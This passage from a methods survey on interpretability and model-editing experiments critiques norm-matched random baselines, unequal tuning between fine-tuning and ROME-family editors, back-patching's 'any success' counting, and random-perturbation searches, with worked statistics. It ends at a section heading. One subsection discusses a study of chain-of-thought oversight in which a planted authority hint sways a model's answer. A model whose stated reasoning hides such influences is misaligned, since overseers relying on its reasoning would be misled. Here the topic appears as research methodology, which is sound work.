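For a weight edit, the equivalent of total norm is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the matrix's entries. The norm can also be calculated separately for each column. If two edits have equal norms in each column, their total norms are also equal, but equal total norms don't guarantee equal column norms.

Cui, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DV-Lens*, matched both. Their method estimates how each column of a weight matrix affects the output after passing through the later layers, then edits the columns most relevant to a concept. To promote a target answer, it changes a selected column $w$ to

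$$w' = w + \lambda\,\lVert w \rVert\,\hat d,$$

where $\hat d$ is a direction of length 1 that should favour the target and $\lambda$ sets the strength. One such edit changed the birthplace of limoncello from the south of Italy to the south of France. Other edits remove the direction for the original answer, or combine removal and promotion. As with ROME, the main test counts only cases where the model began with the original right answer.

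For each edit, Cui and colleagues drew the same number of other columns from the same matrix, with norms of similar rank (within 5% where possible). They replaced $\hat d$ with a random direction and rescaled the update to match the original's columnwise and total Frobenius norms. They discarded any case where the norms differed by more than 2.5%. Across 21 models and ten concepts, the targeted edits succeeded 30.82% of the time and the random ones 3.13%.

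Each edit had only one random draw, so the results can't give a useful p-value for any single edit or show how much the 3.13% would vary across draws. But the average covers many models and settings, and a gap of almost 28 points is unlikely to come from chance in the random draws.

The cause of the gap is less clear because the random arm changes both the columns and the direction. The targeted direction might work just as well in random columns, in which case choosing the columns would add nothing. Testing the targeted direction in random columns and random directions in the targeted columns would separate the two effects.

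The tuning also favoured the targeted edits. Cui and colleagues tried six strengths for each combination of model, operation and module type, chose the one that worked best for the targeted edits on the same ten concepts, and reused it for the random edits. Reusing the strength is part of matching the norm, but a random edit of equal norm may affect the output much less. The 3.13% result is therefore stronger evidence against the idea that any edit of the same norm would work than against the idea that any edit with the same effect on the output would work.

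The success rate also counts different outcomes as success. A removal succeeds if the original answer disappears from the text. In one case the model first placed the Grand Mosque of Paris in "the 10th arrondissement of Paris, France", and the edit counted as a success because the new text no longer mentioned France. With all module types edited together, removal succeeded in 61 of 66 cases at its best setting, promotion in 28 and the combination in 23. Promotion and the combination are closer to repair because they require a new answer to appear.

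*Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence* (Anand, 2026) shows how much can depend on matching norm alone. Anand made 1,000 edits to Qwen2.5-7B with MEMIT, then tested on unedited facts whether the model had become more inclined to believe a false document over its own memory. Random noise with the same norm as MEMIT's edits in each layer had almost no effect. It raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, from 9.80 to 9.90, while MEMIT raised it to 11.49.

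Anand then used stronger noise that lowered the model's score on MMLU, a general multiple-choice test, slightly more than MEMIT did (to 56.5% instead of 60.5%). This noise moved the median log-odds towards the document by 1.25, compared with 1.69 for MEMIT. With only a norm-matched baseline, the shift would have seemed specific to editing, when general damage could produce about three-quarters of it. But MEMIT also reduced the spread of the log-odds across facts to 62% of its original value, which neither the norm-matched noise nor the stronger noise reproduced. The stronger noise left the spread almost unchanged.

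Norm matching also fails if the targeted edit itself breaks the model. In Mistral-7B, one aggressive setting did this, and noise of the same norm did too, so the comparison was between two broken models.

### How exact does the match need to be?

Computers store activations and weights with limited precision, so a rescaled vector may not have exactly the intended length. *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (Shan, 2026) set the strictest rule. If a control's norm did not exactly match the real patch's norm when stored as a 16-bit number, Shan rejected the whole group of runs containing that control. This prevents disputes about how close a match must be, but rejecting groups can bias the sample in the same way as dropping unmatched inputs.

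Such precision rarely decides a comparison. KL grows roughly with the square of the norm, so Cui and colleagues' 2.5% tolerance allows a difference of about 5% in KL, which could not explain a tenfold difference in success. Shan's results show that the content of the control matters more. The patches carried the difference between "next" and "previous" from numbers to letters, or from letters to numbers. Averaged over both transfers, they moved the model 55% of the way to the new answer. At identical norm, patches for the wrong operation moved it 29% of the way, and random directions moved it about 3%.

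| What to match | What it equalises | What it leaves free | When to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total norm | Overall length of the patch or weight update | Direction, spread over positions or columns, output change | As a minimum check on size |
| Norm at each position or column | Length and its spread | Direction and output change | When both arms change corresponding positions or columns |
| Full-output KL on the test input | Total change in that prediction | Which tokens change | To diagnose whether two versions of a patch still disagree |
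| Answer-excluded KL on the test input | Change among the other tokens | The answers' probabilities | As a check on full-output KL |
| Off-target KL | Average change on unrelated prompts | Effect on the test questions | As the main control when testing a diagnosis |
| Score on a general test | Loss of that ability | Norm and other kinds of damage | For weight edits that may harm the whole model |

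## Fine-tuning as a baseline in model editing: unequal tuning effort

Comparing two interventions with the same norm and off-target KL can still be unfair if researchers searched longer for good settings for one of them. Fine-tuning shows how much this can matter. It continues ordinary training on new examples, using gradient descent to adjust the weights in small steps so that the desired answers become more likely. For years, papers on editing facts reported that fine-tuning did far worse than specialised methods such as ROME and its successors. Much of that gap came from how researchers had set it up. A corrected version now beats those methods on most measures, but its designers ran a search for good settings that they didn't run for the other methods.

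### How fine-tuning got its reputation

The usual explanation was that fine-tuning overfits to the edit and makes the model forget other things. One standard baseline, FT-L, trained only the MLP in the layer that Causal Tracing had identified for ROME, and limited how much each weight could change. It also trained on only the last token of the new answer, so the model got no training on the earlier tokens of a long answer.

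Gangadhar and Stratos (2024) showed in *Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning* that fine-tuning needed only a few changes to its training data and objective to catch up with the specialised editors. They made 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J. The edit score below is the harmonic mean of success on the edited prompt, success on reworded prompts and preservation of similar facts, so one low value pulls it down sharply.

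| Method | Edit score |
|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 52.8 |
| Training on the answer only, not the prompt | 54.3 |
| Also adding 15 versions of each prompt with random text in front | 63.7 |
| Also adding 20 unedited facts per edit | 86.5 |
| MEMIT | 85.8 |
| ROME | 50.3 |

The unedited facts helped fine-tuning most. They help protect what the model already knows, which MEMIT does with statistics from Wikipedia text. ROME's score is low because it is a method for single edits. On single CounterFact edits in GPT-2 XL, it still outscored fine-tuning, 89.2 to 83.1.

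The edit score also did not reflect some of the damage. After fine-tuning, a measure of variety in the model's writing fell to 352, compared with 620 for MEMIT. Adding ordinary Wikipedia text to the training brought it back to 609 but lowered the edit score to 84.8.

### One edit at a time or repeated passes

Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, found another fault in the usual baselines. These used what they call depth-first training, in which the model trains on one fact until it has learned it, then moves to the next and never returns. Ordinary fine-tuning is breadth-first and passes over the whole set of facts several times.

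Suppose there are three facts, A, B and C, and each gets 25 updates. Depth-first training makes 25 updates on A, then 25 on B, then 25 on C. Breadth-first training goes through A, B and C 25 times. Both make 75 updates, but in depth-first training the later updates on B and C can overwrite A.

Yang and colleagues compared depth-first and breadth-first training on 1,000 edits from ZsRE, a question-answering dataset, in LLaMA-3-8B. With FT-M, a version of FT-L that trains on the whole answer, switching to breadth-first training raised success on the edited questions from 75.3% to 99.7%, and on rephrased questions from 67.2% to 91.8%. When they edited five groups of 200 facts depth-first, the model ended with 51% success on the first group and 96% on the last. After five breadth-first passes, every group was between 97% and 99%. FT-L stayed at 0% with either order because it trains on the wrong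 tokens in both.

The edited model had still lost much of its general ability, with its average score on general benchmarks falling from 57.3 before editing to 39.3. Mini-batches, which average the gradient over several facts before each update, reduced this damage. If the gradients vary independently, averaging over 100 facts cuts the random part to a tenth. With larger batches, edits carried over slightly less well to rephrased questions.

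Breadth-first training needs all the edits at once, but real corrections arrive over time, so Yang and colleagues propose retraining on the accumulated facts whenever new ones arrive. Suppose 3,000 edits arrive in groups of 100. Training on the first 100, then the first 200, and so on means fitting 46,500 facts instead of 3,000. At their reported 0.27 seconds per edit, this takes about 3.5 hours, less than the 8.25 hours that MEMIT needs at 9.9 seconds per edit. Retraining after every edit would take about two weeks. The repaired baseline is therefore a reasonable comparison when edits arrive in groups, but less reasonable when each edit must take effect immediately.

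### The search over locations

Yang and colleagues also stopped using the location inherited from ROME. In each of LLaMA-3-8B's 32 layers, they tried five options: the whole layer, its attention, its MLP, the MLP's up-projection, and the MLP's down-projection. They fine-tuned each of these 160 locations separately on 1,000 ZsRE edits.

Almost every location gave near-perfect success on the edited questions, much as ROME had at nearly every layer. The locations differed more in their side effects. Early layers were best for rephrased questions, while later layers preserved general ability better. Yang and colleagues prioritized general ability, so they chose the down-projection in layer 22. Their method, LocFT-BF, combines breadth-first training, mini-batches and a selected location.

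The table compares it with three editors from ROME's family after 3,000 edits to LLaMA-3-8B. The figures are percentages, and the models had to write out their answers.

| Editor | ZsRE | CounterFact | WikiBigEdit | WikiBigEdit, rephrased | General ability after WikiBigEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 26.2 | 71.9 | 10.8 | 10.8 | 23.6 |
| RECT | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 14.9 |
| AlphaEdit | 64.5 | 94.3 | 64.7 | 51.2 | 54.1 |
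| LocFT-BF | 99.0 | 99.7 | 98.9 | 73.8 | 56.9 |

WikiBigEdit is the closest of the three datasets to factual repair, because it contains real facts and Yang and colleagues removed every question that any of their three models could already answer.

LocFT-BF scored lower than MEMIT on CounterFact's rephrased prompts (33.2% against 48.5%). These prompts begin with irrelevant text, and MEMIT trains on prompts of that kind. LocFT-BF initially did not, which put fine-tuning at a disadvantage. With the same extra training prompts, LocFT-BF reached 50.9%.

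Yang and colleagues then used fine-tuning to make 100,000 edits to Qwen2.5-72B, which is about ten times the usual model size in this field. Success was 99.8% on the edited questions and 57.6% on rephrased ones, and the general ability score fell only from 64.8 to 62.5. They did not test the ROME-family editors with 100,000 edits or on larger models, so these results show how well fine-tuning scales but can't be used to measure its lead over those editors.

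The repaired baseline also has a weakness that general benchmarks don't reveal. Jeong, Kim and Kang (2026), in *KLOD*, measured locality, the share of predictions on unrelated prompts that stay the same. After 3,000 CounterFact edits to LLaMA-3-8B, locality was 1.9% for LocFT-BF and 15.8% for AlphaEdit. On ZsRE, LocFT-BF scored higher, at 51.2% to AlphaEdit's 36.1%.

### Three ways to handicap a baseline

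The old comparisons were unequal in three ways, and each needs a different remedy.

| Inequality | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Poor implementation | FT-L trains on only the last token of the answer | Check that the baseline can learn its own training examples |
| Less tuning | The baseline keeps its default settings while the new method gets a search | Give both the same search |
| A location chosen for a rival | Fine-tuning uses the layer that tracing selected for ROME | Let the baseline search for its own location |

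More tuning would not have fixed FT-L, because it trains on the wrong tokens at every learning rate. Implementation details can matter even when nothing is obviously wrong. When Yang and colleagues ran LocFT-BF in another training library, its success on rephrased CounterFact prompts in LLaMA-3-8B rose from 33.2% to 71.5%. They attribute the difference to low-level choices, such as whether to average the training loss over tokens or over examples.

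Using layers chosen for another editing method does not always hurt fine-tuning. Gangadhar and Stratos improved their edit score from 86.5 to 91.1 when they trained only layers 3 to 5 of GPT-J, which are among the layers that MEMIT uses. They also trained these layers directly instead of through LoRA, so the choice of layers may not account for the whole gain.

The three problems often occur together. Xiong, Tan and Chen (2025), in *Is Fine-Tuning an Effective Solution?*, studied edits that teach a model a long passage of text. In earlier papers, LLaMA-3-8B edited with FT-L had scored 11.6 and 40.3 out of 100 for how closely its answers matched the passage. Xiong and colleagues varied the tokens they trained on, the number of layers and the components they updated, and whether they used the model's chat format. Their best fine-tuning setup scored 99.95. It also had a higher overall score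 than the best specialised editor, although it preserved unrelated answers less well (81.1 against 86.2).

### What the search cost and who received it

At 0.27 seconds per edit, fitting 1,000 facts at each of 160 locations takes about 12 hours. This is probably an underestimate because training a whole layer takes longer than training one matrix. It also leaves out the time to test 160 edited models on general benchmarks.

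Yang and colleagues did not run this search for the rival editing methods. They tuned the batch sizes but otherwise kept the settings from the official implementations. Those defaults reflect earlier tuning by the methods' developers, but they don't always suit a new model. AlphaEdit succeeded on 64.5% of ZsRE edits in LLaMA-3-8B, 3.3% in Mistral-7B and 2.7% in Qwen2.5-7B.

There is good evidence that the rival methods had room to improve. Li and colleagues, who had shown that MEMIT's earlier layers receive poorly fitted vectors, tried updating only its first and last layers, with a vector fitted for each. After 2,000 edits to Llama 3, this raised success from 65.7% to 99.6% on CounterFact and from 34.6% to 95.9% on ZsRE. They scored edits differently from Yang and colleagues, so the two papers' figures aren't directly comparable, but gains of this size could remove much of LocFT-BF's lead.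 The choice of layers also mattered for RLEdit, which trains a second network to produce the edits. Yang and colleagues tried two simple rules for choosing the layers in Qwen2.5-14B, which gave RLEdit success rates of 8.9% and 30.5%. The same rules gave LocFT-BF 99.0% and 99.5%.

Testing MEMIT at 160 locations would take 440 hours of editing, whereas a 12-hour limit would allow only four trials. The best-performing method could therefore depend on whether the comparison equalises the number of trials or the editing time.

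The search can't explain fine-tuning's success on the edited questions, because almost any location would have worked. In the 72-billion-parameter model, Yang and colleagues chose the layer by a simple rule instead of searching. The search probably matters more for rephrased questions and general ability, where results varied by location. The search used ZsRE and three of the five general benchmarks in the main test, so the results on those datasets may be slightly inflated. But the selected locations also worked on datasets outside the search, with 98.3% success on a set of medical edits in LLaMA-3-8B.

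### The old baseline persists

Some newer papers still use the weaker version. *MuEdit* (2026) uses the depth-first procedure, training its fine-tuning baseline for 30 epochs per edit. In *BetaEdit*, Liu, Liu and Li (2026) report that fine-tuning with LoRA scored 0% after 5,000 CounterFact edits to LLaMA-3-8B, compared with 89.0% for their own method. They gave every method one edit at a time, which they describe as the hardest setting. But they also adapted the ROME-family editors to protect earlier edits, while fine-tuning handled each edit independently. The 0% score is therefore weak evidence of what fine-tuning could achieve with the same information.

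Specialised editing can still outperform fine-tuning in a better comparison. Park and Jo compared the two methods in LLaDA, using constrained fine-tuning that left general ability almost unchanged after 500 edits (76.2, against 76.3 for the unedited model). Specialised editing carried over to reworded prompts substantially better. Because the side effects were about equal, this difference is more informative than an advantage over fine-tuning that has badly damaged the model.

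### How much a longer search gains

If the scores of a method's settings follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 points, the expected best score rises with the number of settings a researcher tries, even though the method stays the same.

| Settings tried | Expected best score, in points above the mean |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 3.1 |
| 50 | 4.5 |
| 160 | 5.3 |

If two identical methods get 50 and 10 trials, the first will appear better by 1.4 points on average, or by 4.5 points if the second uses only a single typical setting. This is an important concern for small leads, but much less so for a lead of 30 points. BetaEdit beat MEMIT by only 1.9 points in the test with 5,000 edits, and Liu and colleagues had tried six values of one BetaEdit setting on the same model, dataset and number of edits.

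Part of the gain from searching is real and part is luck. Some settings are better than others, but a setting can also score well because it happens to suit the validation questions, the ones used for tuning. Let $\tau^2$ be the variance of the settings' true quality and $\sigma^2$ the variance due to luck. If both are normal and independent, the share of the winner's lead that survives on new questions is, on average,

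$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}.$$

If the scores of 50 settings have a total standard deviation of 2 points, the best setting scores 4.5 points above the mean on the validation questions. On new questions, its lead stays at 4.5 points if the differences between settings are entirely real, falls to about 2.2 if half the variance is luck, and disappears if all of it is. Luck alone could produce a spread this large, because at an accuracy of 72% on 500 independent questions, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.72 \times 0.28/500}$, or 2.0 points. Luck usually produces smaller differences when all settings are tested on the same questions, because they share some of it.

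The remaining 2.2 points are a real improvement for anyone who uses the tuned method, but the baseline might have gained just as much from 50 tuning trials of its own.

### Reporting the expected best score

Readers can judge a search better if they see how the best score depends on its length. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed estimating this from the validation scores that researchers already have. If $\hat P(V \le v)$ is the share of trials that scored $v$ or less, the expected best of $n$ trials is

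$$\sum_v v\left[\hat P(V \le v)^n - \hat P(V < v)^n\right].$$

Suppose five settings score 60, 62, 64, 66 and 70. In two random trials, the chance that neither scores above 66 is $(4/5)^2$, or 16/25, so the best score is 70 with probability 9/25. Doing the same for the other scores gives an expected best of 66.3, compared with the mean, 64.4, for one trial. If a paper reported only the 70, readers could not tell how much of it came from trying five settings.

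In one of their examples, a simple classifier and a neural network each received 50 trials on a sentiment task. The classifier had the higher expected score with fewer than 10 trials, and the neural network overtook it with more. Reporting only each method's best score would not have shown that the ranking depends on the number of trials.

Tang, Lee and colleagues showed in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (2020) that the estimate tends to be too low because the formula can draw the same trial twice, which wastes a draw. Averaging the better score over the ten pairs of different trials removes the bias and gives 66.8 instead of 66.3. But Dodge and colleagues found in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (2021) that, of three estimators, the two biased ones led to the fewest wrong conclusions about which model was better. An estimator with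 a small bias can be more useful if it varies less from sample to sample.

Both calculations assume that the trials are random draws from the search space, so they don't suit a manual search, where each choice depends on earlier results. A researcher could apply them to a complete sweep like that of Yang and colleagues, using the scores from its 160 locations to estimate how well someone would expect to do after trying 5 or 20 random locations, without any more training.

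### Giving both arms the same search

The same rules apply when the baseline is a set of random components. Choosing and testing a scaling factor for the ten doubled neurons took 1,200 attempts. Each random set needs to be tuned with the same 20 factors on the same questions, then tested at its own best factor. With 19 random sets, the whole experiment takes 24,000 attempts. Reusing the targeted set's best factor would take fewer attempts, but the random sets would then be scaled by a factor chosen for a different set of neurons.

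Researchers should freeze the test questions before tuning starts and use them only after choosing one setting per arm for the whole test set. Choosing a new setting for each question is a different and much more lenient procedure. If researchers change the method after seeing the test results, those questions have become validation data, and they need new test questions.

Two methods can't always have identical search spaces, but they can share ranges for common settings, such as the learning rate, the number of passes and the location of the edit. Researchers can give each method an equal number of trials to compare how good each can get, or equal computing time to decide which to use in practice. If the two comparisons lead to different conclusions, as they might for MEMIT and fine-tuning, both belong in the paper.

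A method with more hyperparameters (settings that a person chooses before training) can easily get a longer search without anyone intending it. With three values for each, two hyperparameters give 9 combinations and five give 243. Testing the same number of random combinations for each method, say 50, prevents this. The search then covers the more complex method's settings less thoroughly, but that is a real disadvantage of the method. The same number of trials allows a finer search of the simpler method's settings.

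KLOD illustrates the problem because it adds three hyperparameters to LocFT-BF. One stops training once the new answer is likely enough, and two control how strongly the method preserves the model's other predictions. Jeong and colleagues chose their values on 500 ZsRE edits held out from the main test, while LocFT-BF ran with its published settings. On CounterFact, KLOD's locality was 44.8%, compared with 1.9% for LocFT-BF. The standard deviation of KLOD's locality over three random seeds was only 2 points, so neither chance nor a short hyperparameter search is likely to explain the gap.

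The gap doesn't show which of the additions was responsible, though. Jeong and colleagues therefore built a stronger baseline with a more conventional stopping rule and the same two preservation terms. They adjusted the strength of those terms until the baseline did about as well as KLOD on reworded prompts (46.2% against 47.4%). The baseline's locality was then 37.5%. Once it had the same extra hyperparameters, KLOD's lead in locality fell from 43 points to 7.

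## Back-patching and selected random perturbations: counting failed attempts

Some researchers try hundreds of patches on each wrong answer and count it as repaired if any of them works. Their results leave out the failed attempts, so readers can't tell whether the same number of random interventions would have done as well.

### Back-patching

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied two-step questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The model has to get from the song to John Lennon and from Lennon to Yoko Ono. They decoded activations and found that models usually reach Lennon in early layers and Ono in later ones. They attributed failures to the first step finishing too late, when the remaining layers no longer hold the knowledge needed for the second.

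Back-patching gives the model another pass through its earlier layers. The researcher runs the prompt, saves the residual stream after layer $\ell_s$, then runs the same prompt again and inserts the saved vector at the same token after an earlier layer $\ell_t$:

$$h^{(\ell_t)} \leftarrow h^{(\ell_s)}, \qquad \ell_t < \ell_s$$

If back-patching takes a vector from layer 20 and inserts it after layer 8, layers 9 to 20 process it a second time. This gives the model more computation but no new information.

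Biran and colleagues selected errors where the model could answer each step separately but failed the combined question, so a missing fact can't explain them. They ran the test once at the end of the first step ("Imagine") and once at the end of the prompt ("is").

| Model | Layers | Pairs of layers | Repaired at "Imagine" | Repaired at "is" | Luck alone, at 0.1% per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
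| LLaMA 2 7B | 32 | 496 | 41% | 42% | 39% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | 780 | 32% | 36% | 54% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 32 | 496 | 39% | 47% | 39% |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 80 | 3,160 | 57% | 58% | 96% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 496 | 66% | 56% | 39% |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 630 | 63% | 62% | 47% |

### At least one success in 496 attempts

The repair rates, from 32% to 66%, count a question as repaired if at least one pair of layers gave the right answer. A model with 32 layers has 32 × 31/2 = 496 pairs in which the source comes after the target. Suppose each patch had nothing to do with the diagnosis and produced the right answer with an independent probability of 0.1%. The share of questions with at least one success would be

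$$1 - 0.999^{496} \approx 39\%.$$

The last column of the table repeats this calculation for each model. It is illustrative and doesn't estimate the true chance rate, because patches between neighbouring layers tend to give similar answers, so 496 patches amount to far fewer independent attempts. The measured rates also don't rise consistently with the number of pairs. LLaMA 2 13B has more pairs than the 7B model but fewer repairs, and the repair rate for LLaMA 3 70B is far below the 96% in the last column. A fixed chance of success per pair therefore explains these results poorly. But there is no random arm to compare the repair rates with, so the contribution of luck is unknown.

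The pattern of successful layers gives the diagnosis some support. In LLaMA 2 13B, successful patches at the last token mostly moved vectors from upper layers to lower ones, as one would expect if the model needed more time. However, any disturbance in a low layer also has more subsequent layers in which to grow, so patches with unrelated vectors might also succeed more often in low layers.

Sampling from the unmodified model could also produce successes under this rule. If a model gives "Yoko Ono" in 0.5% of its random samples, there is a 92% chance that at least one of 496 samples will include the name. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) distinguishes between answers that are available, meaning at least one sample is correct, and answers that are robust, meaning the model gives them consistently. This rule doesn't separate the two. More varied responses can make a correct answer available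 without making it robust.

Biran and colleagues wanted to quantify the potential of back-patching. They state that it isn't a practical inference method because only some patches give the right answer. It could become one if researchers could choose the layers in advance.

Even a high success rate wouldn't confirm the diagnosis, because a different explanation also predicts that back-patching will help. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) suggests that the early layers recall the later facts too weakly and that a vector from a deeper layer strengthens this recall.

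### Why every right answer survived

Biran and colleagues also ran back-patching on questions that the models had answered correctly, and 100% stayed correct in every model. As before, a right answer counted as preserved if at least one pair of layers left it right. If each patch independently destroyed the right answer 99% of the time, $1 - 0.99^{496}$, or 99.3%, of right answers would still count as preserved. Right answers are even easier to preserve with real patches, because a patch between two neighbouring layers may change almost nothing.

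The 100% therefore doesn't measure harm. To measure it, a researcher has to choose one pair of layers, use that same pair for every question, and count the correct answers that become wrong.

### Auto-Patching: deciding without the answer

In *Auto-Patching*, Jan, Tahory and colleagues (2025) tried to turn the idea into a usable method. They always copied activations from layer 15 to layer 8 of LLaMA 2 7B, and trained a classifier to decide which token positions to patch. The classifier's only input is the activation at a position, so it can't use the right answer to choose a patch that happens to work.

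Auto-Patching raised the share of correct answers from 18.45% to 23.63% on 1,024 two-step questions from the MuSiQue dataset, with a spread of 0.7 points over three runs. Asking the model to reason step by step gave 27.44%. Auto-Patching's gain is a net 53 questions, or about 6% of those the model had got wrong. This is far below the 41% to 42% that Biran and colleagues reported for the same model, but the two results differ in the failures they include as well as in the counting rule. Biran and colleagues kept only failures where the model knew both facts, while many MuSiQue failures may come from missing facts.

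The classifier may have contributed little to the gain. In use, it chose to patch almost every position and skipped only one or two per question, usually a start-of-text marker, an unknown symbol or a full stop. The method therefore comes close to copying the whole question from layer 15 to layer 8. Jan and colleagues' training data also show that 23% of patches at single positions gave a right answer, with no classifier involved. (That figure includes questions the model already got right, and longer questions count more often.)

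Jan and colleagues say that their classifier beat a random one but give no figures. A random classifier that patched half of the positions would also be a poor baseline, since it would make far fewer patches than theirs. Patching every position except the first would better test whether the classifier's choices matter.

The classifier was reportedly trained and evaluated on the same 1,024 questions, which could inflate the result. The inflation is probably small, because a classifier that outputs "patch" nearly everywhere can memorise little about individual questions. Earlier trials could also have informed the choice of layers.

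### A scan that did not hold up

Scanning for the best place to patch can mislead even when the same place is used for every question. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested this on a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*. They gave the model multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, with and without a note that a Stanford professor endorsed a specific wrong option. In 48 cases, the model answered correctly without the note and switched to the professor's option with it.

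To find where the note had its effect, they copied activations from the run without the note into the run with it. Their score $R$, like the tracing effect, is the share of the loss that copying restores, here measured on the margin between the right option and the professor's. They clipped $R$ to between 0 and 1, then compared its average for changed answers and for matched controls, where the note hadn't changed the answer. Copying activations at a place responsible for the error should give a higher $R$ in the changed cases.

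One scan covered 33 changed cases and 33 controls at 144 places (six layers by 24 token positions). Patching some places seemed to restore the changed cases more than the controls, but even if none of the 144 had a real effect, we would expect about seven to pass a test at the .05 level. When Li and colleagues patched the selected places together, the changed cases recovered less than the controls. They also got a negative result when they selected places on some changed cases and tested them on others. None of their seven tests established that patching restored the changed cases more than the controls, and only the scan, which used the same cases for selection and testing, suggested it.

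In another of the seven, Li and colleagues removed only part of the selection. They chose candidate layers on separate cases but still took the best layer and position within each test case. Each test case therefore still had its own small search, much like a question in the back-patching experiment.

The negative results don't show that patches raised the margin more in the controls, because $R$ divides a patch's gain by the drop the note caused, and that drop can be small in a control. If the note lowers the margin from 5 to −3 in a changed case, a patch that adds 2 gives an $R$ of 2/8, or 0.25. If the note lowers a control's margin only from 5 to 4.8, a patch that adds 0.2 gives an $R$ of 1. Cutting off values of $R$ below 0 also distorts the average, because patches that raise and lower the margin equally often will then average above 0. Reporting the raw change in margin as well would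 avoid both problems.

### Random vectors with fewer chances

A study can include a random arm and still give it a shorter search. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) recovers right answers by copying hidden states between runs. To check whether the content of a state $h$ matters, the study rotates it towards a random perpendicular direction $\hat u$ while keeping its length:

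$$\tilde h = \lVert h \rVert\left(\alpha\,\frac{h}{\lVert h \rVert} + \sqrt{1-\alpha^2}\;\hat u\right)$$

At $\alpha = 1$ the patch is unchanged, and at $\alpha = 0$ it keeps only its original length. Success fell steadily as $\alpha$ fell, but 20.7% of patches still gave the right answer at $\alpha = 0$. The study concludes that a generic disturbance accounts for about a fifth of the effect.

The figure applies to single patches that had already worked with the real state. The researchers left out patches that had failed because noise might turn some of them into successes by chance, but a random arm is supposed to measure those chance successes. If a question had five working patches and each noisy version succeeded independently 20.7% of the time, at least one would succeed on 69% of such questions, before counting the other places. A fair comparison would try random vectors everywhere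 the researchers tried real ones and count successes by the same rule.

### Neural Thickets

The largest searches of this kind change a model's weights at random. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) create up to 5,000 slightly different models by adding random noise to all the weights. They score each model on 200 questions, keep the best 50 and combine their answers to each test question by vote. With 5,000 models, the search alone requires a million answers (5,000 × 200). Gan and Isola describe the method as essentially best-of-N selection among weights instead of among answers.

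The results were competitive with standard training methods on several tasks. Gan and Isola concluded that large models are surrounded by a dense "thicket" of specialists, so a random perturbation often produces a model that is better at a given task. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, no random perturbation of a model with 0.5 billion parameters matched the original. For a model with 32 billion parameters, 64% did at least as well. A single random change that preserves or improves a large model's score is therefore unremarkable.

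Some of the improvement was only in formatting. Gan and Isola broke down the GSM8K results for a model with 3 billion parameters and found that 19.0% of the test questions became correct because the answer was now in the required format, and 12.3% because the answer itself was now right.

### The same gain without changing the weights

Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (October 2026) reproduced the gains in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* and tested whether they depend on where the noise is added. Much of their work used OLMo-3-7B-Instruct on Countdown, a task where the model must combine given numbers to reach a target.

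| What varied between the 50 voters | Selected on 200 questions? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (one answer from the original model) | No | 66.6% |
| Noise in all the weights | Yes | 90.8% |
| Noise in one component of the first layer | Yes | About 87% or more |
| A random bias on the output scores | Yes | 90.7% |
| Ordinary random sampling | No | 92.1% |

Noise in any single component of the first layer recovered at least 85% of the gain from noise in all the weights. Noise in the matrices that compute attention patterns recovered 85% to 89%, and noise in the other components recovered 96% to 103%. A researcher who suspected one of these components could perturb it, select the best versions, let them vote and report a gain of more than 20 points. The same search on any other component in the layer would produce a gain within about four points of that.

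For the random output bias, Dufour and colleagues draw one random number per vocabulary token for each voter and add it to that token's logit at every step, so each voter slightly favours different words. A gain from this procedure can't identify a faulty component, because it leaves every component inside the network unchanged.

A small change to the weights also acts mostly by shifting the logits. Dufour and colleagues used a linear approximation to predict these shifts. When the noise changed the model's most probable token, the approximation predicted the same new token 89.7% of the time. The perturbation's location affects the pattern of shifts, but many patterns can provide enough variety for voting.

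### What selection added

The individual voters were not much better than the original model. On 200 fresh Countdown questions, the original scored 67.7%, randomly perturbed models 69.4% and the selected ones 69.7%. The best single model gained 11 points on the questions used to select it but only 2.4 on the test set, so most of its initial gain was luck, as is also the case in long hyperparameter searches.

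Such ordinary models reach 90% together by voting. If 20 of 50 voters give the right answer and the other 30 are split among many wrong ones, the right answer wins even though most voters are wrong. Ordinary sampling with a vote reached 92.1% without any selection.

Selection matters more when the original model is weak. Qwen2.5-1.5B originally scored 12.5% on Countdown. Sampling and voting raised this to 24.9%, selected weight noise to 33.2% and selected output biases to 40.4%. Searching helped here, but the improvement didn't require changing a component.

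Gröger, Wen and Brbić ran a smaller version of the search on 18 models in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models* (November 2026). They tried 300 perturbations, kept the best 20 and tested these on separate questions. On GSM8K, at least one of the 20 still helped in 12 of the models, but on average only about four still improved the score. They think a random perturbation works when it happens to push the model into a state that training could also have reached. They found more successes for behaviours that tolerated larger changes to a trained push. These results are compatible with some perturbations having real effects, but they also show that many perturbations selected by a search fail on new questions.

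These experiments mainly concern reasoning, with some coding, writing and chemistry, so the size of the effect on factual recall needs a separate test. A Countdown problem has many steps at which a small change can lead to a better solution. If a model consistently places Paris in Italy, perturbed copies may all repeat the mistake, in which case voting can't correct it. Counting a question as repaired when any copy answers correctly could still produce many apparent repairs.

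A test on factual questions should also check for changes in how often the model gives each answer. On a chemistry task, selected perturbations raised Qwen2.5-1.5B from 6.3% to 31.9%, which is exactly the score for always naming the most common type of reaction. Selected output biases reached the same score. Similarly, if most of the correct answers to a set of factual questions were "France", a search could succeed by finding a model that outputs "France" more often.

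### Giving the random arm the same search

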